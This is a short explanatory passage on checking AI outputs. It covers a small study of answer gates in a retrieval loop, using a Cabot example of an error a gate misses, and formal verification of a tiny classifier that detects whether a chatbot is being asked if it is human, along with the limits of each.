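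The evidence is limited to 47 runs on five questions. The versions with gates also had other controls on the loop, such as a limit on how much retrieved text the model receives, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement. Afoud and Wu wanted to study wrong answers that look finished, but the small model never got far enough to produce any, so the effect of the checks on them remains untested.

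A gate accepts any error that its rule does not cover. For example, the correct answer to one question, about the son of an Italian navigator who explored for England, is Sebastian Cabot. A gate that requires a person's name from the retrieved text would also accept his father, John Cabot. The model judge might catch this error, but in this study it was the same model that produced the answer.

Formal verification can cover a small component beside a language model. One set of competition problems uses a classifier that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. Software converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier has about 4,000 parameters. The researchers generate variations of a question and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checks that the classifier recognises every point in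 the box. But a new way of asking may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.
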